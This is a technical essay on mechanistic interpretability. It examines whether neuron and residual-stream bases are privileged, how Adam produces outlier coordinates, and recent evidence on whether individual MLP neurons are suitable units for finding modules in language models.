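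The reconstruction is far from exact. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces of the decomposition in place and 2.94 with only those of non-zero importance, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of adversarial search reasonably well but broke down completely by 160. The team argues that full robustness would not be desirable. The decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders, which replace MLP layers with sparse approximations, to reach the same accuracy when each method used its standard training, but not when the training objectives matched.

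Rank-one pieces are also smaller than modules. The 2026 paper introduces a method for clustering the pieces into larger components but rarely uses it in its analyses, because the individual pieces were usually interpretable on their own.

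## What makes a neuron basis privileged, and what that permits

An MLP neuron is a justified unit for a partition only if its axis is more than a convention. Researchers express this by calling a basis privileged, but the word covers three claims that need separate evidence:

- The architecture singles out the axes. The network applies some operation to each coordinate separately, so different axes would give a different function.
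- Training aligns activity with the axes. Activations along them have different statistics from activations along other directions.
- The axes are meaningful. Each one carries something a person could describe, or does a single job.

The architecture singles out the axes of MLP hidden neurons because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two pre-activations are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, apply the ReLU and rotate back, we get 1 and −1 instead. The earlier argument about ReLU layers showed that only reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons can be undone after the ReLU without changing the result.

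*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) defines activation functions that commute with every rotation, such as one that changes a vector's length but not its direction. A hidden layer with such a function has no special axes, so the paper treats separate neurons as an artefact of the functions chosen to build a network. This is true, but in an ordinary MLP the activation function is part of the computation, so the network's output depends on the axes.

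An elementwise function can also cause alignment. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses an activation function whose axes the experimenter can turn at will:

$$\sigma(x) = \sum_i \tanh\big(\max(0,\, x\cdot b_i)\big)\, b_i,$$

where the $b_i$ are unit vectors. According to *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), activations tended to line up with these vectors, and the alignment moved when the vectors did.

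Unlike a layer of neurons, the residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity acting on it, and the weights that read from it can absorb the normalization gains. A trained model therefore gives the same output if the stream is rotated and the weights that read from and write to it are adjusted to match. If the stream's coordinates are privileged, training must have made them so.

### Outlier coordinates and kurtosis

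In large transformers, a few residual stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues counted any value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier, and found outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model. This is surprising if the axes are arbitrary, because a large feature should then point in a random direction, and one of size 20 would contribute only about $20/\sqrt{1280} \approx 0.56$ to each coordinate.

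To avoid depending on a threshold, they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the $d$ coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ of one token's stream vector, with mean $\mu$,

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

A standard way to draw a random direction is to take independent samples from a normal distribution and scale the result. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of their sum therefore look like normal samples, whose kurtosis is 3. If 1,279 coordinates are standard normal samples and one has the value 20, the kurtosis rises to about 74. As the outlier grows, the kurtosis approaches the number of coordinates.

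The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A value well above 3 shows that the axes are unusual, but a value of 3 does not prove that they are arbitrary, because normally distributed features would also give 3. Kurtosis also can't show whether an unusual coordinate means anything.

### Training with rotated axes

Elhage and colleagues then tested whether LayerNorm was the cause, since its mean subtraction and separate gains depend on the axes. With single-gain RMSNorm instead, the model performed equally well, but its activations were at least as heavy-tailed. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) removed the learned gain altogether. Outliers still appeared, and this version had the highest kurtosis in their comparison at 130 million parameters.

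Rounding was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. These rotations do not restrict the functions a model can learn, and both models performed essentially as well as the baseline.

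| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's axes | Kurtosis in the axes of the layers' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Far above 3 | The same axes |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Similar to the baseline |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared along the axes of the weight matrices rather than those of the residual stream. When each layer had its own rotation, no two layers shared axes, and the outliers almost vanished. A single layer therefore seems to be weakly biased toward its own axes, and large outliers develop when many layers are biased toward the same ones. The models trained equally well either way, so transformers do not need their layers' axes to be aligned.

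Elhage and colleagues concluded that the most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimizer used to train most transformers. They presented this as provisional because they had reached it by elimination and could not rule out other mechanisms.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Adam's path depends on the choice of axes. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and changes the weight by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt v + \epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Gradient descent changes the first weight three times as much as the second. Adam divides each entry by its own size, so it changes both weights by the same amount. If we first rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them, Adam steps along the gradient, as gradient descent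 does.

If a model has no separate gain for each coordinate, an optimizer that doesn't depend on the choice of basis should produce no outlier coordinates. The usual random starting weights have the same distribution in every direction, and training preserves this symmetry if rotating the weights simply rotates every later update. A coordinate could then stand out only by chance, which is very unlikely in a large residual stream. The argument fails with separate gains, even for plain gradient descent, because a rotated network generally has no equivalent with one gain per coordinate.

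In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) worked out which optimizers make the same update, up to that rotation, when the space shared by two factors of a matrix product is rotated. A head's query and key matrices are one such pair of factors. Gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo have this property. Muon, for example, writes its averaged gradient matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$ and uses $UV^\top$ as the update. Multiplying the gradient by a rotation $Q$ turns the update into $UV^\top Q$, which is the same update in rotated axes. The updates of Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor depend on the choice of axes, and for Adam the only exceptions are reordering the axes and flipping their signs.

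Singh tested this by training pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair initially computed the same function but had different rotations inside their attention heads. Control pairs differed only by tiny noise. After one step with Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs differed by four orders of magnitude more than those of the noise pairs. By the end of training, the rotated pairs' query-key products were 56% apart. With gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the noise pairs. With Muon, the rotated pairs drifted apart later, but the noise pairs did so by the same amount. Adam therefore affects what a head learns as well as the axes in which the head stores it. The experiment rotated only the heads' internal coordinates, so it doesn't show what causes outliers in the residual stream.

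### Comparing optimizers

The most direct test for the residual stream is to train the same model with different optimizers. One comparison trained a 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum. However, SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

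*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared more optimizers on a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The paper's OrthoAdam applies a fixed random rotation to the gradients, computes Adam's update in the rotated axes and rotates the update back. This keeps Adam's adaptive steps without tying them to the weights' axes. The SGD runs in the table were eight times longer than the others.

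| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam is the most informative because the two models have nearly the same perplexity and training length. It strongly supports the suspicion about Adam's axes. But all five models also used a single normalization gain and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. Kurtosis was 323 with OrthoAdam and the standard softmax, and 381 with the modified softmax and a separate gain for each coordinate.

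The standard softmax matters because it forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1. When a head has nothing useful to attend to, it usually attends to the first token, where the most extreme outliers occur. The optimizer is only part of the cause. In a longer run of the GPT-2 model with the standard softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis on tokens after the first from 142 to 20. In a Llama 2 model of similar size, kurtosis on those tokens was 170 with or without OrthoAdam. It fell to 7 only when OrthoAdam was combined with the change to the softmax.

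He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They used SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes that it computes from the gradients. Their kurtosis measure compares the typical sizes of different coordinates and has a minimum of 1, so its values are not comparable with those above. In a model with 125 million parameters, switching from Adam to SOAP at the same learning rate lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. They also reduced kurtosis while keeping Adam, by removing the normalization layers and making other changes to keep training stable. In models with seven billion parameters, it then stayed below 10, compared with more than 600 for the standard design. They suggest that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization before each layer and optimizers that scale each coordinate separately.

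The largest test of Muon supports the same conclusion. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and found an excess kurtosis of 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon. It fell to 0.04 only when the Muon model also had a single gain in its normalization and learned matrices next to the embedding and unembedding. The Muon models still used Adam for the embeddings, which could reintroduce favoured axes, and the added matrices spread any resulting outliers over many coordinates. The model without outliers averaged 41.4 over ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model.

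Switching to Muon after pretraining has only small effects. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two.

Adam may benefit from the axes it favours. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024) found that it trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space. This is consistent with the results of Elhage and colleagues, who rotated the residual stream but left each MLP neuron's axis in place. It is harder to reconcile with the OrthoAdam results, where performance barely dropped. Even if the axes do help training, that would not show that a single stream coordinate has a meaning.

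### Why outliers do not justify grouping stream coordinates

Residual stream coordinates are poor units for a partition because a rotation changes the groups without changing the network's computation. This is true even when some coordinates have outlier values, since a random rotation removes the outliers too.

An identity that He and colleagues use to explain outliers makes the point more precise. Let $x_a$ be the stream vector of token $a$, and let $K_{ij} = \sum_a x_{ai}x_{aj}$ measure how strongly coordinates $i$ and $j$ vary together. Then

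$$\sum_j K_{jj}^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} K_{ij}^2 = \sum_{a,b}(x_a\cdot x_b)^2.$$

The right side contains only inner products between tokens, which a rotation preserves, so rotation can only move a fixed total between the two sums on the left. The first sum is large when a few coordinates dominate, and the second is large when different coordinates vary together. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) describes Adam and SOAP in these terms, with Adam isolating outliers and SOAP spreading the variance across directions.

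Outliers are also too few to define a partition of the stream. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, they occurred in 2% to 5% of the coordinates, and knowing that a coordinate is an outlier doesn't tell us which others to group it with. Kaul and colleagues note that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input, and they hypothesize that these coordinates are artefacts of the optimizer with no meaningful content. If an outlier direction does matter, a method that doesn't depend on the axes can still find it, because activations along it remain unusually large after any rotation.

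Stream coordinates can behave like persistent units without being privileged. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found that most coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B are strongly correlated from one layer to the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and called this unexpected because the stream has no privileged basis. However, each layer adds its output to the existing vector. If the addition is small compared with the variation already there, activity along every direction will be correlated between layers. To show that the coordinates are special, one would need to find stronger correlations for them than for random directions.

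A direction can also be important without belonging to a fixed set of axes. In a 2026 forum post, Guda proposes organizing the stream around the unembedding vector of the token that the model predicts. That vector rotates with the stream and changes with the prediction. Guda removed this direction, found the few remaining directions with the most variance across prompts, and scrambled the activity along them at every generation step. The output first differed from normal after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 23 tokens for a random 12-dimensional subspace. High-variance directions would probably matter more than random ones under any scheme, so this is limited evidence for organizing the stream around the unembedding vector. Still, a claim about meaning needs this kind of evidence, which does not depend on the stored coordinates.

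The same reasoning suggests testing stream coordinates by computing n-cut in the stored axes and again after many random rotations. A clearly lower score in the stored axes would show that training had aligned the network's connections, and not just its largest activations, with those axes. Even then, the result would support a particular set of directions, which we could follow through any rotation.

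### What the architecture permits for MLP neurons

The exact symmetries change at most an MLP neuron's label and scale. A partition of neurons can therefore be equivariant under them, unlike a partition of residual stream coordinates.

A privileged neuron basis justifies using neurons as nodes, provided that rotation and rescaling also leave the edges unchanged. Virtual weights meet this condition if they are adjusted for the spread of each neuron's activations.

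The architecture does not guarantee that each neuron belongs to only one module. In the second of the two copying networks described earlier, every hidden neuron contributes to both outputs, even though the ReLU makes that network's neuron basis as privileged as the first's. Assigning a neuron to either output's module separates it from the other output, which it also helps compute. Superposition creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. Whether neurons in real networks mostly do one job has to be tested empirically, because the activation function does not determine it.

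### Neurons that are nearly linear or fire together

The argument for neurons depends on the activation function acting nonlinearly on the data. A ReLU neuron that is on for every input passes its pre-activation through unchanged, and if other neurons in the layer are also always on, its axis is no longer privileged. Suppose two neurons have pre-activations $z_1$ and $z_2$ that always lie between 4 and 6. We can replace them with $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2 + 2$. Both stay positive, so the ReLU changes neither, and the next layer can recover the original values by undoing the rotation and adjusting its bias. Always-on neurons can therefore be mixed more freely than the synchronized neurons described earlier, which required a matrix with no negative entries.

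Privilege is therefore partly a matter of degree. We can measure it by the share of the variance in a neuron's output that is explained by a linear function of its pre-activation. For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activations are normally distributed with mean zero, this share is 73%. If the mean is two standard deviations above zero, so that the neuron is on for 98% of inputs, it rises to 99.5%. GELU neurons can also be nearly linear when their pre-activations are close to zero. There, $\mathrm{GELU}(z)$ is about $0.5z + 0.4z^2$, so for pre-activations of size 0.1 the quadratic term is only about 8% as large as the linear term.

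Synchronized neurons cause a similar problem. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this kind of freedom one reason a network's features are hard to see in its weights and activations.

Neither problem requires us to give up neurons altogether. If several neurons in a layer are nearly linear or nearly synchronized, we can treat the subspace they span as one node. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of their activations, and let $W$ and $V$ be the weights into and out of the block. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then the squared edge strengths $\mathrm{tr}(W^\top\Sigma^{-1}W)$ and $\mathrm{tr}(V\Sigma V^\top)$ stay the same however we mix the neurons. In the six-node network with positive inputs, the two hidden neurons are synchronized, so they become a single node and the hidden layer can't be divided. This is the right result, because the network computes a single linear map on those inputs.

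The need for merging varies with the model and the data. If most neurons in a layer had to be merged, the architecture would still privilege the neuron basis, but that basis would be of little use for the partition. A researcher can check this by mixing the most nearly linear or synchronized neurons, confirming that the outputs barely change, and testing whether the groups stay the same.

### Training history as evidence

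Another objection is that a real network has a particular set of weights and a particular training history. Nobody rotated those weights, and Adam favoured their coordinates during training, so the network's axes and scales may be evidence about its mechanism.

Two networks that compute the same function can develop differently with further training. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, took a checkpoint of a transformer with 124 million parameters and rescaled pairs of matrices whose scales cancel, such as a head's query and key matrices. The validation loss was almost unchanged when training resumed, but the final perplexity was 3.78 higher than in the control run. Restoring the balance between the paired matrices during the resumed training brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the control. Kim also proves that no standard optimizer treats such rescaled networks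 equivalently at a shared learning rate.

Scale and axes therefore matter for questions about learning, such as whether fine-tuning one module would disturb another. A measure for such questions should use a smaller symmetry group, containing only the symmetries that the optimizer's updates also preserve. For Adam, this group excludes general rotations and rescalings, while for plain gradient descent it can include rotations but not rescalings. The measure would then describe the network together with its optimizer, and changing the optimizer could change which neurons are grouped into modules.

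A network's training history can suggest where to look for modules in its current computation. Because Adam favours certain axes, groups of residual stream coordinates are more plausible candidates in a model trained with Adam than in one trained with SGD. But if training did place modules along those coordinates, a measure that searches over subspaces should find them without assuming the axes in advance.

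## Evidence on whether individual neurons are the right units

The activation function fixes the axis of each MLP neuron, but a neuron can still have more than one role. For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that neurons in trained models usually have multiple roles, and they looked for other units. Some studies from 2026 dispute this belief.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

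In the best-known early example of a neuron responding to unrelated things, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. On this view, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in the Transformer Circuits Thread, described features as vectors over the neurons and used sparse autoencoders to find them.

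Early measurements supported the move away from individual neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) notes that the median neuron in the 2023 paper scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Another early test, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, compared the interpretability of learned features with that of neurons, random directions and principal components. The learned features scored better than neurons and random directions. Part of their advantage could have come from a learned threshold that silences weak activations, but they still scored better without it. The first 30 or so of 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, and the rest were not noticeably better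 than neurons.

### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Many studies took the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the neuron baseline, but these are residual stream coordinates, which the architecture does not privilege. Arora and colleagues used the MLP's hidden neurons instead.

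They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. The main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind of sentence, they estimated every unit's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb, using 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept the units with the largest effects and set all others to their average activation. If $m$ is the preference for the correct verb, a circuit's faithfulness is

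$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})},$$

averaged over 40 held-out pairs. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. Removing a good circuit should also destroy that preference.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. With integrated gradients, sparse autoencoder features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. This gap closed with RelP, a method that holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values on the current input and so needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results. Hidden neurons also did better than MLP outputs in tests on two Gemma 2 models.

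The team also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. These results show that some neurons in the circuit have interpretable roles, but it is unclear how many do, because the researchers chose the 23 by hand.

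The edges in these circuits meet the invariance requirements set out earlier. Let $v_t$ be the target neuron's activation, $A_{s\to t}$ the source's estimated contribution to it, and $A_t$ the target's contribution to the output. The edge weight is

$$\frac{A_{s\to t}}{v_t}\,A_t.$$

Scaling the target by $c$ multiplies both $A_{s\to t}$ and $v_t$ by $c$ but does not change $A_t$, so the edge stays the same. This also holds for negative $c$, which the linear branch of a SwiGLU neuron allows. Rotating the residual stream does not change the edge either.

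### One job or several

Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Poles can serve as nodes in a graph, but flipping the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's linear branch swaps its two poles, so a partition of the graph must swap their labels too.

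Cammarata proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that start with one concept and extend to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one treats as a single thing.

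*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports the accompanying experiments, which address three questions. They use Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts.

- *How many neurons matter at once?* Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by 2.9%.
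- *How many roles does a neuron have?* The team traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.
- *Can a short description predict a neuron?* Given only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

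The second result is the most relevant to modularity because it defines a neuron's role by its connections. Two inputs that a person would see as unrelated can count as one mode if the network handles them through the same circuit. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. It uses the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). *J-space, open models* (Elie) describes the technique as nudging the residual stream at some layer, recording how the final layer responds, and averaging over many texts to get a matrix $J$. If $w$ is a neuron's output vector and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $W_U J w$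 shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Rotating the residual stream's axes doesn't affect this result, because the changes to $w$, $J$ and $W_U$ cancel.

Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both when a prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

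They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. This supports using virtual weights to connect neurons in distant layers. It does not show that individual coordinates of the stream are meaningful, because the result concerns whole output vectors and would hold under any rotation shared by all layers.

### Comparisons with other axes

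None of these numbers alone shows that neurons are special. If 90% of random directions in the same layer also seemed to have one main function, the audit's result for neurons would mostly reflect its lenient criteria.

Arora and colleagues come closest to a direct test of sparsity. Each coordinate of an MLP output is a weighted sum of all the layer's neurons, so they are comparing single neurons with dense mixtures of neurons. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller, even though they came from a much larger pool. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer and only 4,096 output coordinates. But the two spaces differ in more than their axes, so it would be a cleaner test to rotate the hidden activations themselves and search for circuits in the rotated coordinates.

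Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of neurons' roles, but their headline numbers rest on other comparisons. The 2.9% is measured against the intact model, the 95% against random text, and the 73% against the repairable damage. These comparisons measure how well neurons do, but not whether other axes would do worse.

Random axes provide a baseline for judging how sparse neuron activations are. After a random rotation, the coordinates of any activation vector look like samples from a normal distribution. The 7.8% of coordinates largest in magnitude, the share kept in the Qwen experiment, then account for about 38% of the vector's squared length. If the top 7.8% of neurons accounted for much more than this, activations would be much sparser in the neuron basis than along random axes.

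However, an untrained network would beat them too. Suppose both branches of a gated layer receive independent, normally distributed inputs, and the gate is a ReLU, which is close enough to the real one for a rough estimate. Half of the activations are then zero and the rest are products of two normal variables, which are often very large or very small. The largest 7.8% hold about 79% of the squared length although the network has learned nothing. A win over rotated axes would therefore show mainly that the layer has an elementwise gate. To credit training, researchers would also have to compare the trained neurons with those of a randomly initialized model. (Squared length is only a rough guide to loss, so neither percentage predicts how much worse the model's predictions would become.)

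If the experiment ranks neurons by raw activation, the result depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's linear branch. A neuron with activation 1 and an output vector of length 10 adds more to the residual stream than one with activation 5 and an output vector of length 1, but the ranking would drop it first. Ranking by activation times the length of the output vector avoids this problem.

For claims about meaning, random directions are a weak opponent. A random direction mixes thousands of neurons, so a rater will rarely find a simple description for it. A more demanding control would mix neurons in pairs, replacing activations $a$ and $b$ with

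$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

If each of the two neurons has one job, the jobs are unrelated, and the activations are of similar size, both mixtures should have two unrelated jobs. Across many such pairs, an audit that finds one main job for 90% of neurons should find one for very few mixtures. If it found one for most mixtures too, the 90% figure would be little evidence that individual neurons are the right units.

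Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure needs a similar control. A direction with no readable content cannot contribute two concepts, so a low rate of neurons contributing two is informative only if most neurons contribute at least one recognizable concept and mixtures of neurons often contribute two. Likewise, the finding that neuron outputs keep their meaning across layers is evidence about neurons only if other directions of similar size keep their meaning less well. If those directions keep it at least as well, the stability is a property of the residual stream.

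Learned features have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialized transformers and obtained interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Such scores can therefore be high even when a model has learned nothing, and descriptions of neurons may have the same weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Matching sparse autoencoders is therefore only weak evidence in favor of neurons, though it does remove one reason to prefer the more elaborate method.

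### Data, weak activations and size

Some critics ask whether the findings extend beyond the text researchers used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that explanations have to hold on unusual inputs because interpretability is meant to help with unexpected behaviour. The post suggests testing them on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, random strings of words, rare tokens that cause strange outputs, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A neuron could have one role in ordinary text and another in any of these.

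The same concern applies to partitions based on activations, because a neuron that links two modules only on rare inputs will barely affect the average. Researchers could compute the groups separately for each kind of text and count how many neurons change groups.

A second criticism is that the positive results depend on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that their descriptions are also most precise there. Cammarata replies that weak activations usually occur on related material. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. That defence seems reasonable for describing one neuron, but weak activations in many neurons could still matter together. The 2.9% rise in loss from ignoring them is small but real. For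 a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, it would raise perplexity by about 6%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. The study held the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The table gives the results for the four families without experts.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
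|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% instead of 37.9% in Gemma 3), but more neurons in total. In the model that Goodfire tested, about 8% of neurons were kept, not counting the always-active shared expert, which was left untouched. Including it raises the share to about 18%, or to 12% if one ranks all the neurons together.

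These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues. Each of those circuits has to explain only one choice between two verbs, with everything else held at its average, while inneratom-ai required the model to predict all of its text almost as well as before. A module for one narrow behaviour can be small even if processing a token takes hundreds of thousands of neurons.

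The study also found that the router can make expert neurons look more selective than they are. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons respond to few distinct tokens partly because few reach them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on token identity.

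Other researchers doubt that the debate changes much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

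There is some evidence that neurons are useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without labelled training examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. These results support building a partition from neurons only indirectly, because a unit can be useful without being the best one.

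### Whether superposition explains trained models

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easily interpretable, but after architectural improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% were. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated ones. The original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and so rejects the idea that the network had stored the car feature there for later use.

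This seriously challenges the old example, but it concerns an image model. For language models, Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the layers have neurons in total, so it has to compress features. The MLP neurons have less need to, while superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also notes that the 2026 parameter decomposition by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found fewer active MLP components than there are MLP neurons.

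The last point is only suggestive, because that decomposition was far from exact and may have missed components. The arguments about interference and compression are plausible and fit the neuron results. They also imply that clean neurons would solve only part of the problem of measuring modularity. In a crowded residual stream, accidental overlaps would still add spurious edges to a graph of virtual weights, so researchers would need edges based on activations and their effects, such as those of Arora and colleagues.

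### Partitions of language-model neurons

A few studies from 2025 and 2026 group the neurons of language models. The largest is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that support a common computation, without specifying the behaviours in advance. It found thousands, including groups for grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of held-out prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer.

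This is good evidence that some behaviours have compact neuron groups. For the remaining 90% of prompts, the behaviour may need more than 128 neurons, the method may have missed the right group, or neurons may not be the right units. Passing the test within one layer also does not show that a module handles a behaviour from input to output.

*ADAG* (2026), from the same team as the neuron circuits, automates the grouping that the team did by hand for the Texas example. It describes each unit in a circuit by two profiles, one for what drives it and one for what it affects. Two units count as similar only if both profiles match, and spectral clustering then sorts the units into non-overlapping groups. If the similarities are cosines, as in the paper's measure of cluster quality, multiplying a neuron by a positive number does not change them. Unless the profiles correct for the sign of the activation,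 flipping a SwiGLU neuron's sign could change them, because the method sets negative similarities to zero.

Groups of neurons that do not overlap within one circuit can still overlap across circuits. A neuron might belong to one group when the model names a capital and to another when it completes a password tool's name. Even a neuron with a single effect need not belong to a single module. The circuits for computer security and for the Bible both use the "John" neuron, for example, so a partition has to assign it to one of them or to a third module that serves both.

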